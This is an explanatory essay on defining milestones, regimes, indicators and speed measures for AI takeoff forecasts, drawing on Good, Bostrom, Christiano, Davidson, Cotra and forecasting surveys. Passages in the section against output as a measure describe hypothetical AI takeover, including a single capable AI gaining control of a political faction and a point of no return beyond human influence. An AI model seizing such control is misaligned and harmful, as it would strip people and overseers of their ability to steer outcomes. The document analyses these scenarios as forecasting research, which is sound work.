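# Defining milestones and regimes in AI takeoff forecasts

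## What takeoff forecasts are and why their milestones need definitions

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff forecast predicts when that period will start, how long it will last and how different the world will be at the end. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), for example, a pilot study from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, starts from economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. People who disagree about whether takeoff will be slow or fast are often timing different things.

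### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

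Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design a successor twice as capable, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. On paper, capability becomes infinite after two years. Now suppose each doubling is harder than the last and takes twice as long. After fifteen years there have been only four doublings, and progress is still slowing. The machine can design a better machine in both cases, as Good assumes, but only the first case leads to an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general objection that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the process has to wait for something that AI cannot supply.

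Most people now discuss Good's idea under the name recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In steps:

1. Researchers use an AI system to write code and run experiments for the next model.
2. With that help they find better training methods sooner than they would have alone.
3. The next model, built with those methods, is better at AI research than the one before.
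4. It takes on more of the work on its own successor, and the cycle repeats.

Writers disagree about how much of the cycle has to run without people before the name applies. Some use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, could cover almost every technology in history. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it only for a system that can design and develop its successor autonomously. No system has met that standard. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, but it remained much weaker than people at choosing goals.

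*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is sceptical that the remaining human part is small. The recent gains are largest on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as coding, and may not carry over to the rest of research. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the researchers behind those papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the research, because they did not take feedback or start again when an approach had plainly failed. Anthropic replies to this sort of objection that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at, and only rarely from flashes of insight. It adds that even if AI never acquires good research judgement, each person can steer far more work than before, so the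 acceleration could still compound.

A fast takeoff does not strictly need recursive self-improvement. AISafety.info, an introductory reference site, notes that ordinary improvements made by humans could produce a sudden leap in AI, and that recursive self-improvement could be gradual, at least at first.

### What AI progress runs on

Whether the cycle speeds up or dies down depends on what goes into it.

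Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Increasing it requires more chips, electricity and money, as well as sites for data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into ability. Progress in them is usually measured by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same level of ability. A common estimate is a threefold improvement a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at that rate, a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. Progress can also be measured by how much more capable a model becomes with the same amount of compute. Both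 measurements are difficult. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of models with similar ability and different compute. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. Their comparisons gave savings from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of around tenfold a year, and they consider the method quite unreliable.

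Research labour is the work of thinking up improvements, building them and interpreting the results. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. AI enters the cycle through research labour, since a model that writes and debugs code adds to the supply without more hiring.

Experiments are the trial runs that show whether an idea works, and they use chips too. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If AI multiplied the labour by ten and the chips stayed the same, a lot of ideas would sit in a queue. How far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments is one of the main things forecasters disagree about, and the attempts to measure it so far are inconclusive. (Data is a further input, and some researchers think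 that most of what passes for better algorithms is really better data.)

Forecasters often combine compute and algorithms into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. This measure can show the effect of faster software research alone. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, efficiency would grow ninefold a year and effective compute 36-fold. On the logarithmic scale that forecasters use for growth, that is about 1.4 times the old pace. The pace less than doubles because training compute still grows fourfold a year.

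The multiplication assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a logarithmic scale, 88% of the efficiency gains it could account for came from changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute. The main one was the switch from an older network design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case, in which capability is training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and algorithmic efficiency, *A*. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 does nothing. If real algorithms behaved like that, a takeoff driven by software alone would stall until more chips arrived. They may not, though.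 Perhaps researchers found methods that suit large scales because compute was growing, and would have found other methods if it had not been.

### When the cycle sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues boil the question down to a single condition. Hold staff and chips fixed, and suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. Does the rate at which new improvements arrive rise by more than 1%, or by less? If it rises by more, the growth rate goes up as algorithms get better, and progress accelerates under its own power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and write the condition as

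$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. *A* is algorithmic efficiency, the dotted *A* is the rate at which it improves, and *C* is AI capability. The term before the plus sign is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is usually well below one because the easy discoveries come early. The product after the plus sign is the recursive part, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and that AI finds better algorithms. Growth is exponential if the sum is one, and the growth rate falls over time if the sum is below one.

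With rough figures for the other quantities, they calculate that the sum passes one if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, makes research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has averaged 9% per point, but they think it has been rising, so the latest points may be worth more. The estimate takes the roughly fourfold increase in output that Anthropic staff reported from using the company's models and spreads it over the 16 points those models had gained since early 2025. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true average below 9%.

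### Milestones, regimes, indicators and thresholds

That calculation has several kinds of thing in it that forecasts often run together. They are easier to see in an outbreak of flu.

Suppose a city's health officials count how many flu patients its hospitals admit each day. The count is an indicator, a quantity they can observe now that bears on what is coming. The officials decide to open an emergency ward if the count reaches a threshold of 400. The first day it reaches 400 is a milestone, an event with a date that someone can forecast and later check. For some weeks, each infected person infects more than one other, so the outbreak grows by itself. Those weeks are a regime, a period that follows a different pattern from the one before.

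The regime can be well under way before anything dramatic happens. If the hospitals admit 50 patients a day and the number doubles weekly, the outbreak is already sustaining itself, but the milestone is still three weeks off. A small outbreak might also grow for a while, run out of people to infect and never fill the ward. Nobody can observe the regime directly, so officials have to infer it from indicators, usually a little late.

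In the AI case, the return on each point of capability is an indicator and 15% is its threshold. Self-sustaining acceleration is a regime, and the border at one works much as it does for flu. An example of a milestone is an AI model fully training its successor, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% or greater chance of happening by the end of 2028, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This milestone and this regime could easily occur without each other. An AI might train a successor that is barely better than itself, and no acceleration would follow. Or acceleration might begin while people were still doing part of the work, since the condition doesn't require full automation. A forecaster who gives one date for "recursive self-improvement" has not said which of the two it is for.

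### Who uses the definitions

Forecasters need a date, so they need an event that two people could agree had happened even if they disagreed about everything else.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. These frameworks depend on the company being able to tell when a model has reached them, which can be unclear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

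Governments need warning early enough to act. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise officials to decide in advance which observations would make them rethink their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. They also advise officials to ask whether a forecast is about an ability existing in a laboratory, its wide use, or its effects on society. For example, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

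A definition that suits one of these users may be useless to another. For example, a count of flu deaths can settle a bet about a flu season, but it comes too late to help a hospital decide whether to open another ward.

### Why the wording matters more as the event gets closer

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily "double or triple" the median forecast. The median is the time by which the person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Cotra's own milestone for automated AI research contains a 25% cut-off that Cotra calls pretty arbitrary.

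The flu outbreak shows why. With 50 admissions a day, doubling weekly, the outbreak will reach 100 a day in one week, 200 in two and 400 in three. A forecast made at the first admission would have put 100 between six and seven weeks away and 400 between eight and nine, about 30% longer. The gap between 100 and 400 is two weeks in both forecasts, but it is a larger share of the wait when the wait is short.

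Better definitions will not make everyone agree. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines. But without fixed definitions, nobody can tell whether forecasters disagree about timelines or are just using terms differently.

A forecaster therefore starts by choosing how to measure the speed of a takeoff, then specifies what an AI system must be able to do at each milestone and how much faster research must go at each stage. Next, the forecaster distinguishes a merely unpredictable period from a catastrophic one and defines what would count as catastrophe, takeover or a point of no return. The forecaster then chooses indicators and decides what evidence would show that a threshold has been crossed. Forecasting the dates, and revising them as evidence comes in, is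 worthwhile only after these steps.

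## Choosing how to measure the speed of a takeoff

Some measures of takeoff speed track AI's abilities, while others track its effects on the world. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that AI could gain its abilities quickly and still take decades to change the economy, if regulation or a shortage of equipment held it back. AI could also gain its abilities slowly and the effects of many years' progress still arrive almost together, if more advanced AI gets into use with less delay.

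### Timing AI's abilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the speed of takeoff by the time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* describes these categories as close to common usage. They are useful for asking who would have time to react, since governments can build new institutions over decades but not in a few days.

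In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann doubts that there will be a clear starting point for Bostrom's measure. AI has a different mix of strengths from people. For example, it was far better than any human at chess while it still lacked common sense. By the time an AI matches people at every task, including its weakest, it will probably be far better than them at most tasks. If so, human-level AI comes near the end of the takeoff, and Bostrom's measure misses most of it.

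Davidson measures from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to the point when it could readily automate all of them. The percentages weight each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there are enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone doing the task, so a highly capable model that took a whole data centre to run would not count.

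Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. AI could reach 5% through a single success such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the world. At 20%, it could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. (World output was about $100 trillion, and about half of that went to workers.)

An advantage of this measure is that Davidson can calculate it:

1. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. Anything from ten times to 100 million times seems plausible.
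2. With human investment alone, effective compute for the largest training run grows about threefold a year, so the gap takes around eight years to cross.
3. A fuller model adds bottlenecks, which stretch the eight years to 12. It then adds AI's own contribution to research and to the economy, which cuts the 12 years to five.
4. Over the whole range of plausible inputs, the median is about three years. One run in ten takes less than 0.8 years and one in ten more than 12.5.

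Davidson also expects less than a year between human-level AI and superintelligence. Most of Davidson's takeoff is therefore over before Bostrom's begins.

Nobody has a good way to measure what percentage of tasks AI could automate, and a list of tasks from 2020 goes out of date as people invent new kinds of work.

### Timing the economy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. He expects the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

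The test was meant to capture a disagreement about the years before AI becomes extremely powerful. Christiano argued that somebody will build a worse version of any powerful AI first, and that the worse version will have almost as large an effect. On that view, the world will already be changing rapidly when the most powerful systems arrive. People who expect a fast takeoff think the weaker versions will be much less useful, so the world may look fairly ordinary until shortly before the most powerful ones arrive.

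A fast takeoff in this sense would be very unusual. AI Impacts checked estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC and found two apparent cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took up to four times as long. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, a period with sparse records.

Davidson turns the test into a number by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output takes 24 years to double and then eight, the ratio is three. The ratios were between two and three for the four doublings from 1100 to 1913, and have been below two since. Davidson counts a ratio of two or less as slow and four or more as fast. He expects a couple of ratios of three or four during takeoff. A simpler measure in the same report is the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%.

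Baumann would instead track the share of the world economy that comes from autonomous AI, and time its rise from, say, 10% to 90%. This works whether AI is a single system or spread through every industry. Baumann also suggests replacing calendar time with economic time, in which one doubling of world output counts as about 20 years, the time a doubling takes now. In a takeoff lasting 40 economic years, output quadruples, even if that takes only five calendar years.

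AI's share of spending can understate how much work AI does, because people spend a smaller part of their income on a task when it becomes cheap. AI could do most of the world's work and still account for a modest part of the world's spending.

There might also be no takeoff. Matthew Barnett, who compiled a list of takeoff definitions, uses "no takeoff" for the belief that economic growth will never become very high, perhaps never more than 30% in a year, even after people develop advanced AI. Someone can believe this and still expect superintelligence, or expect AI to have a very large effect by ordinary standards. For example, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a scenario by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI helps output nearly double over 20 years. That takes growth of about 3.5% a year, far below 30%.

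### Speed, continuity and concentration

People often call a takeoff "slow" when they mean that progress will be smooth, or that no single company will get far ahead of the others. It is better to treat these as three separate claims.

Continuity depends on how far progress departs from its trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate happen in one step. For example, computer chess gained a bit over five years of progress at once in 2007. Grace (2020) reported on 37 technological trends and found ten jumps worth more than a century of previous progress. This sample makes such jumps look more common than they are, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain them.

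Smooth progress can still be extremely fast. AI Impacts notes that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little quicker than the last. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but still too dangerous to ski down.

Christiano's test can classify a steady trend as a fast takeoff. In a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano imagines that AI can do everything people do, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is one unit and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one unit to three, raising the total from two units to four. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to one unit. With a little human growth as well, world output doubled over those four years, so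 takeoff is slow in this case.

If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces half as much as people, and takes the total from 1.5 units to three. In the previous four years, the total rose from about one to 1.5, well short of doubling. This counts as a fast takeoff, although neither trend has a jump in it. Christiano once put the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at 30%, but raised it to 40–50% in that reply, with most of the probability close to the boundary.

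Concentration describes how many projects share in the progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve until the rest of the world could not control it. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people's inventions build on one another, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Even so, Hanson has argued that growth could be fast, with machine intelligence making the economy double in months.

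A faster takeoff makes it more likely that a single project ends up far ahead, because AI advances have less time to spread.

"Slow" is also misleading about dates, because a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test can reach superintelligence sooner than a fast one. Useful early AI systems attract money for chips and help with research, so later systems arrive earlier than they would if the early ones were nearly useless and people had to do more of the work themselves. Davidson similarly says that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for it. This comparison holds difficulty fixed, but people who expect a slow takeoff often also think that powerful AI is harder to build, in which case it may well come later.

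### Two futures under each definition

In two hypothetical futures, world output is growing 3% a year and AI becomes able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030.

In the first future, which I'll call the ramp, businesses put AI to work quickly.

Output doubles from 2031 through 2034, growing 19% a year, and doubles again in 2035. Human-level AI arrives on 1 January 2035 and strong superintelligence three days later.

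In the second future, the jump, AI is too expensive for most uses, and regulators keep it out of many others. With less money and less help from AI, research takes longer. Human-level AI arrives at the start of 2036 and strong superintelligence at the start of 2038. Output grows 3% a year until the end of 2037, then doubles in 2038.

To estimate AI's share of the economy, suppose also that people's output keeps growing 3% a year, AI produces the rest, and total output keeps doubling every year after the first one-year doubling.

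| Measure | Ramp | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI to strong superintelligence (Bostrom) | Three days: fast | Two years: moderate |
| Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling (Christiano) | Yes: slow | No: fast |
| AI able to automate 20% of tasks to 100% (Davidson) | Five years | Six years |
| Growth of 5% a year to 20% (Davidson) | Four years | No gap |
| AI's share of the economy from 10% to 90% (Baumann) | About six years | A little over three years |
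| The same rise in economic time (Baumann) | About 68 years | About 66 years |
| Largest one-year gain in output, in years of the previous trend (AI Impacts) | About six years | About 23 years |
| Growth never above 30% a year (Barnett) | No, so a takeoff | No, so a takeoff |
| One project or many (Yudkowsky and Hanson) | Could be either | Could be either |

Bostrom's and Christiano's measures rank the two futures in opposite order. The ramp is slow by Christiano's test, yet it reaches superintelligence three years sooner.

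The ramp also only just passes that test. If growth were 18% a year instead of 19%, output would rise by 94% over the four years and the ramp would count as fast. It fails the eight-year version because output more than doubles over 2034 and 2035 but rises by only 95% in the eight years before that.

The size of a discontinuity depends on the trend used to measure it. Doubling takes 23 years at 3% growth, so the jump achieves 23 years of progress in one year. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls anything from 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity. The ramp's doubling in 2035 equals only four years of progress at the 19% growth rate just before it, but a forecaster who still treated 3% as normal would also count it as 23 years.

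The two takeoffs are almost the same length in economic time. If human output barely grows, total output has to rise about tenfold for AI's share to go from 10% to 90%, and a tenfold rise takes the same number of doublings at any speed. Economic time is therefore a poor guide to how long people would have to react.

### Explosive growth and bottlenecks

Economists who study these possibilities usually talk about "explosive growth," a term they use in two ways. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) mean growth about ten times faster than now, a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. If the economy now grows 3% a year, that means around 30% a year, so the ramp's four years of 19% growth would not qualify.

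The more technical meaning is self-sustaining acceleration in the whole economy. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* defines growth as explosive when every dollar spent on running AI eventually brings in more than a dollar of output, some of which can pay for more AI. Growth that rose from 3% to 3.3% and then 3.6% might be explosive in this sense but not in the first. Steady growth of 30% would be explosive only in the first sense.

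The main reason to doubt either kind is that thinking is only one of the things an economy needs. No amount of clever design replaces the bricks in a house. Economists often represent this with a formula in which one input substitutes poorly for another. A simple version is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{-1/2} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{-1/2}\right)^{-2}$$

where *Y* is output, *L* is cognitive work and *K* is physical equipment, all starting at one. Ten times as much cognitive work raises output to 2.3, and 100 times as much raises it to 3.3. Even an infinite amount cannot raise it above four. Davidson's model has a similar ceiling of about four while equipment and technology stay fixed.

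But they would not stay fixed for long. AI could design better machines and help build more of them, which would raise the ceiling. The main disagreement is over how quickly it could do that. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including bottlenecks and regulation, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. This is a much weaker claim than saying explosive growth is likely. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity still differ by orders of magnitude, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute.

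### The case against using output

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues against using economic output to measure takeoff. He thinks the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to influence the outcome, matters most and could easily come before growth picks up. AI's abilities would cause both, but different abilities might cause each, and after different delays, so we would need a reason to expect them to happen together.

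There are good reasons to expect economic growth to come later. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people, and companies have to test new products and build factories. But gaining control of a political faction might take only one very capable AI, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. A government might also keep its best AI for itself, so the economy never benefits from it.

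Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but economic growth did not really take off until around 1850. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, another copy of the essay, readers argued over whether growth was already unusual by then. Davidson's figures give some support to those who thought it was. World output took 539 years to double in the period ending in 1500, but only 223 in the period ending in 1820. Growth had probably begun to accelerate before 1850, though most of the conquest still came before the very rapid growth.

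One reply is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can take over, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate roughly 30% of human tasks, and by then it might also have the skills for a takeover. Christiano still expects growth to come first, partly because AI should make it much quicker to develop and release new products. If product cycles shrink from years to months, most of the delay that Kokotajlo relies on disappears.

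So far, output does seem to lag. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 economic signs of a takeoff, finds output growth still around its historical average and no decisive evidence of takeoff. But these findings cannot settle whether a point of no return would come first, because both sides would expect them at an early stage.

Economic output has advantages as a measure because governments already publish it and it tends to correlate with military power and technological progress. It also affects AI. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, growth funds further investment in AI.

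Kokotajlo's own proposal is harder to use. It defines a slower takeoff by the conditions in the period before the first potential point of no return:

- whether there are smaller failures to learn from
- whether the AI systems are diverse
- whether people are alarmed about the risks
- whether many projects share in the progress
- whether the world is already changing in strange ways

Kokotajlo accepts that this definition is imprecise, but prefers it to a precise definition of the wrong thing. This is reasonable for someone deciding what to worry about, but the definition gives a forecaster nothing definite to check predictions against.

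Davidson's compromise of stating the main forecast in terms of AI's abilities and reporting output beside it seems better. Forecasters can also estimate when AI will speed up AI research by a given amount, which should happen well before any change in world output. Each forecast should give the starting point, the end point and the number of years between them, and leave out the words "slow" and "fast".

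## Defining what an AI system must be able to do

Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will "match human accountants" by 2030. Two people could look at the same AI that year and disagree about whether the forecast was right. One might only require it to prepare tax returns correctly, while the other also expects it to talk a nervous client through an audit. They might disagree about whether to compare it with an average accountant or the best in the country, and whether it counts if an hour's work costs $2,000 in computing rather than $2. They might also disagree about whether good test results are enough or accounting firms must already rely on it.

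Anyone who defines a capability milestone has to choose which tasks count, which people to compare the AI with, how much the AI may cost, how fast it must work and whether it has to be in use.

### From the laboratory to society

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to distinguish three stages. Capability existence is when an AI system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the ability has a large, measurable effect on something like productivity, jobs or national security.

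For example, an AI might be able to do an accountant's job in 2028, firms might use it widely by 2032, and the number of accountants might only start to fall in 2037. Each of these is a reasonable date for "AI replaces accountants."

The gaps between the stages can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing took two to four decades to rise after factories began to adopt electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will be as slow, because software spreads over the internet almost instantly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A very capable AI might also help companies adopt it. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory or a firm around a new technology.

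Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, split the process more finely. The stages are a method, such as a language model; a product, such as a code editor built on it; early adoption, such as individuals using the editor to make simple apps; and adaptation, such as extreme personalisation. RAND's "deployment" covers both the product and its early adoption, so a forecaster who uses that stage should say how many users a system needs to count as deployed.

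A test result is evidence about the first stage only, and sometimes weak evidence. OpenAI's GDPval is an expensive test made of realistic tasks from many American jobs. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the test's release, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI thinks this is because the test misses part of what real work involves. Another possible explanation is that companies had barely begun to use the models, and the score would be the same either way.

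Some people instead define milestones by what goes into an AI, such as training compute. Governments can check these inputs more easily than ability. Sarma and colleagues consider compute a crude measure, because the same amount can produce models of different ability and companies can stay just under a limit.

In war games that RAND ran in 2024, the policies players recommended varied dramatically with how much time they thought they had and how they defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with broadly human-level ability.

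### Comparing AI with people

The most widely quoted milestones come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. The survey asked about two of these milestones.

High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047.

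The other milestone is full automation of labour, which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable." An occupation is fully automatable once machines, without human help, "can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers." The combined forecast gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the equivalent date for the first milestone.

Both questions included instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury.

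On paper, the two definitions should give nearly the same date. An accountant's job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do the accountant's job, and everyone else's. You could argue that a job is more than the sum of its tasks, but it is hard to see that taking 69 years. Most of the gap probably comes from how people read the questions. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused it, but they suggest several possibilities:

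- Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking of difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away.
- People may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks."
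- Some may have answered about when businesses would adopt the machines, despite the instruction.

The last mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment," although the question explicitly excludes that requirement.

Changing how a question is framed can move the forecast date by many years even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and the other half for its chance of happening by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 2040 (17 years away) with the first wording and 2057 (34 years away) with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

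The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is much smaller for early dates. The researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. For later dates, the gap has been more than 60 years in every survey. In the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, researchers expected full automation to take 122 years.

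The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a newer, much more detailed milestone. Its panel forecast when a commercially available AI would "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation." The AI must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

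The median expert expected this in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events, expected it in 2047.

| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Forecasting Research Institute's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Every occupation | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
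| Compared with | "Human workers" | "Human workers" | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 |
| Cost | Less than people | Less than people | Up to five times as much as people |
| In use? | Not required | Not required | On sale, but not necessarily in wide use |
| Median date | 2047 | 2116 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The dates in the last column assume that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such an AI existed. The panel's median estimate of the chance of this was 80%. If we treat the median answers as one person's forecast, the 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 becomes an overall chance of 40%. The experts gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore makes the forecast about seven years too early.

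The panel's dates are no earlier than the survey's, which is odd because the panel's milestone leaves out physical work and a tenth of the other tasks, and allows a higher cost. The panel also made its forecasts after more than two years of rapid progress. But its milestone requires better performance than an ordinary worker's. The forecasters were also different people, and they had to predict what a panel would agree on. We cannot tell from the dates alone which of these differences mattered.

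*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a survey that used another version of the milestone, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Naming a year is useful because the standard would otherwise rise as AI improves and people use it to do their jobs better.

Two hypothetical examples give a rough idea of how much the other choices matter. Suppose the median accountant scores 60 on some test, an accountant at the 90th percentile scores 75 and the best scores 95. An AI that scores 60 today and gains five points a year matches the 90th-percentile accountant in three years and the best in seven. Or suppose an AI can already do a lawyer's work, but at five times the lawyer's cost. It already meets the panel's cost limit. If its running cost halves every year, it will take a little over two years to become cheaper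 than the lawyer, as the definition of high-level machine intelligence requires.

All these dates are opinions, and opinions about AI have often been too cautious. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert about 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel that month how long such tasks would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less.

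### Removing the people

Cotra avoids choosing which person to compare AI with by asking how much a whole sector's output would fall if nobody could work in it any more. For farming, the answer has always been 100%, because even machines as useful as tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle without people.

Cotra defines three milestones with this test:

- Adequacy is the first time the loss is less than 100%, because machines can keep producing something by themselves, however little.
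- Parity is the first time that removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the first time that removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached this point, at least for anyone who cares about the cost of winning a game. A person can still help to draw by agreeing with the computer about every move, but adds nothing.

Imagine an AI company whose researchers could make ten improvements a year without AI. As its AI gets better, its output might change like this:

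| | People alone | AI alone | Together | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 10 | 0 | 15 | 100% | 33% |
| Adequacy | 10 | 1 | 20 | 95% | 50% |
| Parity | 10 | 10 | 30 | 67% | 67% |
| Cotra's cut-off for full automation | 10 | 60 | 80 | 25% | 88% |
| Supremacy | 10 | 210 | 200 | None (5% gain) | 95% |

In the first four rows, the two losses add up to more than 100%. People and AI are each more productive with the other's help, so removing either also takes away the extra output they produced together. At parity, for example, they make a total of 20 improvements working separately but 30 working together.

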